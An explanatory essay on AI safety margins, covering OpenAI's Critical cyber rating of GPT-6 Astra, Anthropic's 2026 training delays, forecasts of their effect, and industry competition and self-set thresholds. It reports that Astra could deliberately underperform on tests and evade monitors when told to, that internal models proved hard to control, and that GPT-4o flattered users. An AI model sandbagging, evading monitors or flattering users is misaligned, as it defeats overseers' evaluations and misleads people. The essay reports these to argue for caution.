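OpenAI treated Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, as a possible danger less than a month before confirming that it was one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out its "Critical" level for hacking, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company put Astra in isolated test environments, began monitoring everything the model did with tools, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security rules.

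On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level. By then experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that could run commands on a victim's computer once the browser opened a single file. It had also turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control. During a test meant to cover known flaws, it had found and used two unknown ones. In December, results on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network further supported the rating.

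If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have protected Astra 25 days later than it did. It would probably have made some of the changes anyway, because it was already rebuilding its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

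OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The model could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, though OpenAI saw this only when testers had told it to evade the monitors. This is still a reason to use a wider margin for such models, because their low scores are less reassuring than those of a model that can't hide its ability.

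### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model, a step that went further than adding safeguards to a finished one. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, would start in January at the earliest instead of November, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay.

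CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for them, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. In terms of the simple model, Anthropic was waiting for its safeguards to match its estimate of the models' capabilities.

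As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters doubt that these measures will gain much time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026, for the AI Futures Project) estimates how far each would postpone various milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

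| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

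These estimates hold only if the waits apply to every new model. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The figure is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during a waiting period, and that model is only a little worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

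In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the offer of 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure, rather than 50.

A developer can catch an underestimate during a short wait, even if the wait hardly slows progress, as long as there is time for enough testing. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its network in four days, so 14 days is enough to discover that a model is a much better hacker than its developer thought, but not enough for an eight-week laboratory trial with beginners. However, Anthropic has promised only to keep the model out of one kind of research during the wait, not to test it thoroughly, and without thorough tests its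 estimate of the model's abilities wouldn't change.

### Models that may be too dangerous to release

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

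OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The article gives no test results, and its sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how many employees hold this view or how good their evidence is. If the employees are right, though, a margin alone can't solve these companies' problem. A developer following the rule has to use the next stronger set of safeguards, which is possible only if someone has built it. Otherwise, the only cautious choices are to restrict the model severely or not to train it.

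### GPT-2 and false alarms

Critics of precaution often bring up GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had called the warning excessive from the start, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others objected that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. The delay also gave limited protection, since two young researchers had built their own version by August.

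GPT-2 looks harmless today, but people couldn't have been sure of that in February 2019. Hindsight makes an unneeded precaution look less reasonable than it was. Even a good rule for when to add safeguards will produce mostly false alarms. In the invented example, safeguards were worth buying at a 10% chance of danger, so about nine in ten purchases would turn out to be unnecessary. Ten purchases would cost $500 million and prevent, on average, $1.6 billion of damage.

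False alarms also do harm that this sum leaves out, because people who remember them may ignore the next warning. A developer can limit this harm by saying what it doesn't know. OpenAI did this well in its August 2026 statement by saying only that it couldn't rule out a specific, published level.

### Lost benefits and competition

A safety margin also restricts some people who would have used the model well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some that had nothing to do with hacking. Interrupting legitimate security work can make people less safe, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) raises a broader version of this worry. He recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years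 later, and argued that failing to build AI would deprive people of similar cures.

Competition can make a company abandon a safety margin even when it agrees that the danger is real. In the invented example, if a competitor that skips the safeguards takes $150 million of business from the company that buys them, the total cost of the safeguards to that company rises from $50 million to $200 million, more than the $160 million of damage they prevent. If both companies bought them, neither would lose customers to the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to make coordination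 possible.

Recent events suggest that the pressure is real but not overwhelming. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors clearly didn't treat it as a disaster, though one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks and was the subject of rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking.

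### Who sets the threshold

Companies that set their own safety thresholds can also change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when the company put Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy at the time had no public definition of ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for that level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Companies have good reasons to revise early guesses, since nobody in 2023 knew how to measure these abilities. But outsiders can't check whether a company has really ruled out a level that it hasn't publicly defined. The American disclosure laws don't solve this, because they let developers choose their own thresholds.

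Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the companies' pauses last summer as a first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Amodei also wants rules that bind everyone, and would let the government block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei's plan gives companies a reason to build better safeguards, since those would let them continue. But it depends on someone noticing that a model has reached one of those levels, so it could fail if the model is underestimated. A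 limit on computing power would work even if everyone misjudged the model, though it would also slow harmless research.

A safety margin also protects only against dangers that developers have thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI had no threshold for a chatbot's influence on its users, so wider margins for weapons and hacking would not have stopped the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.
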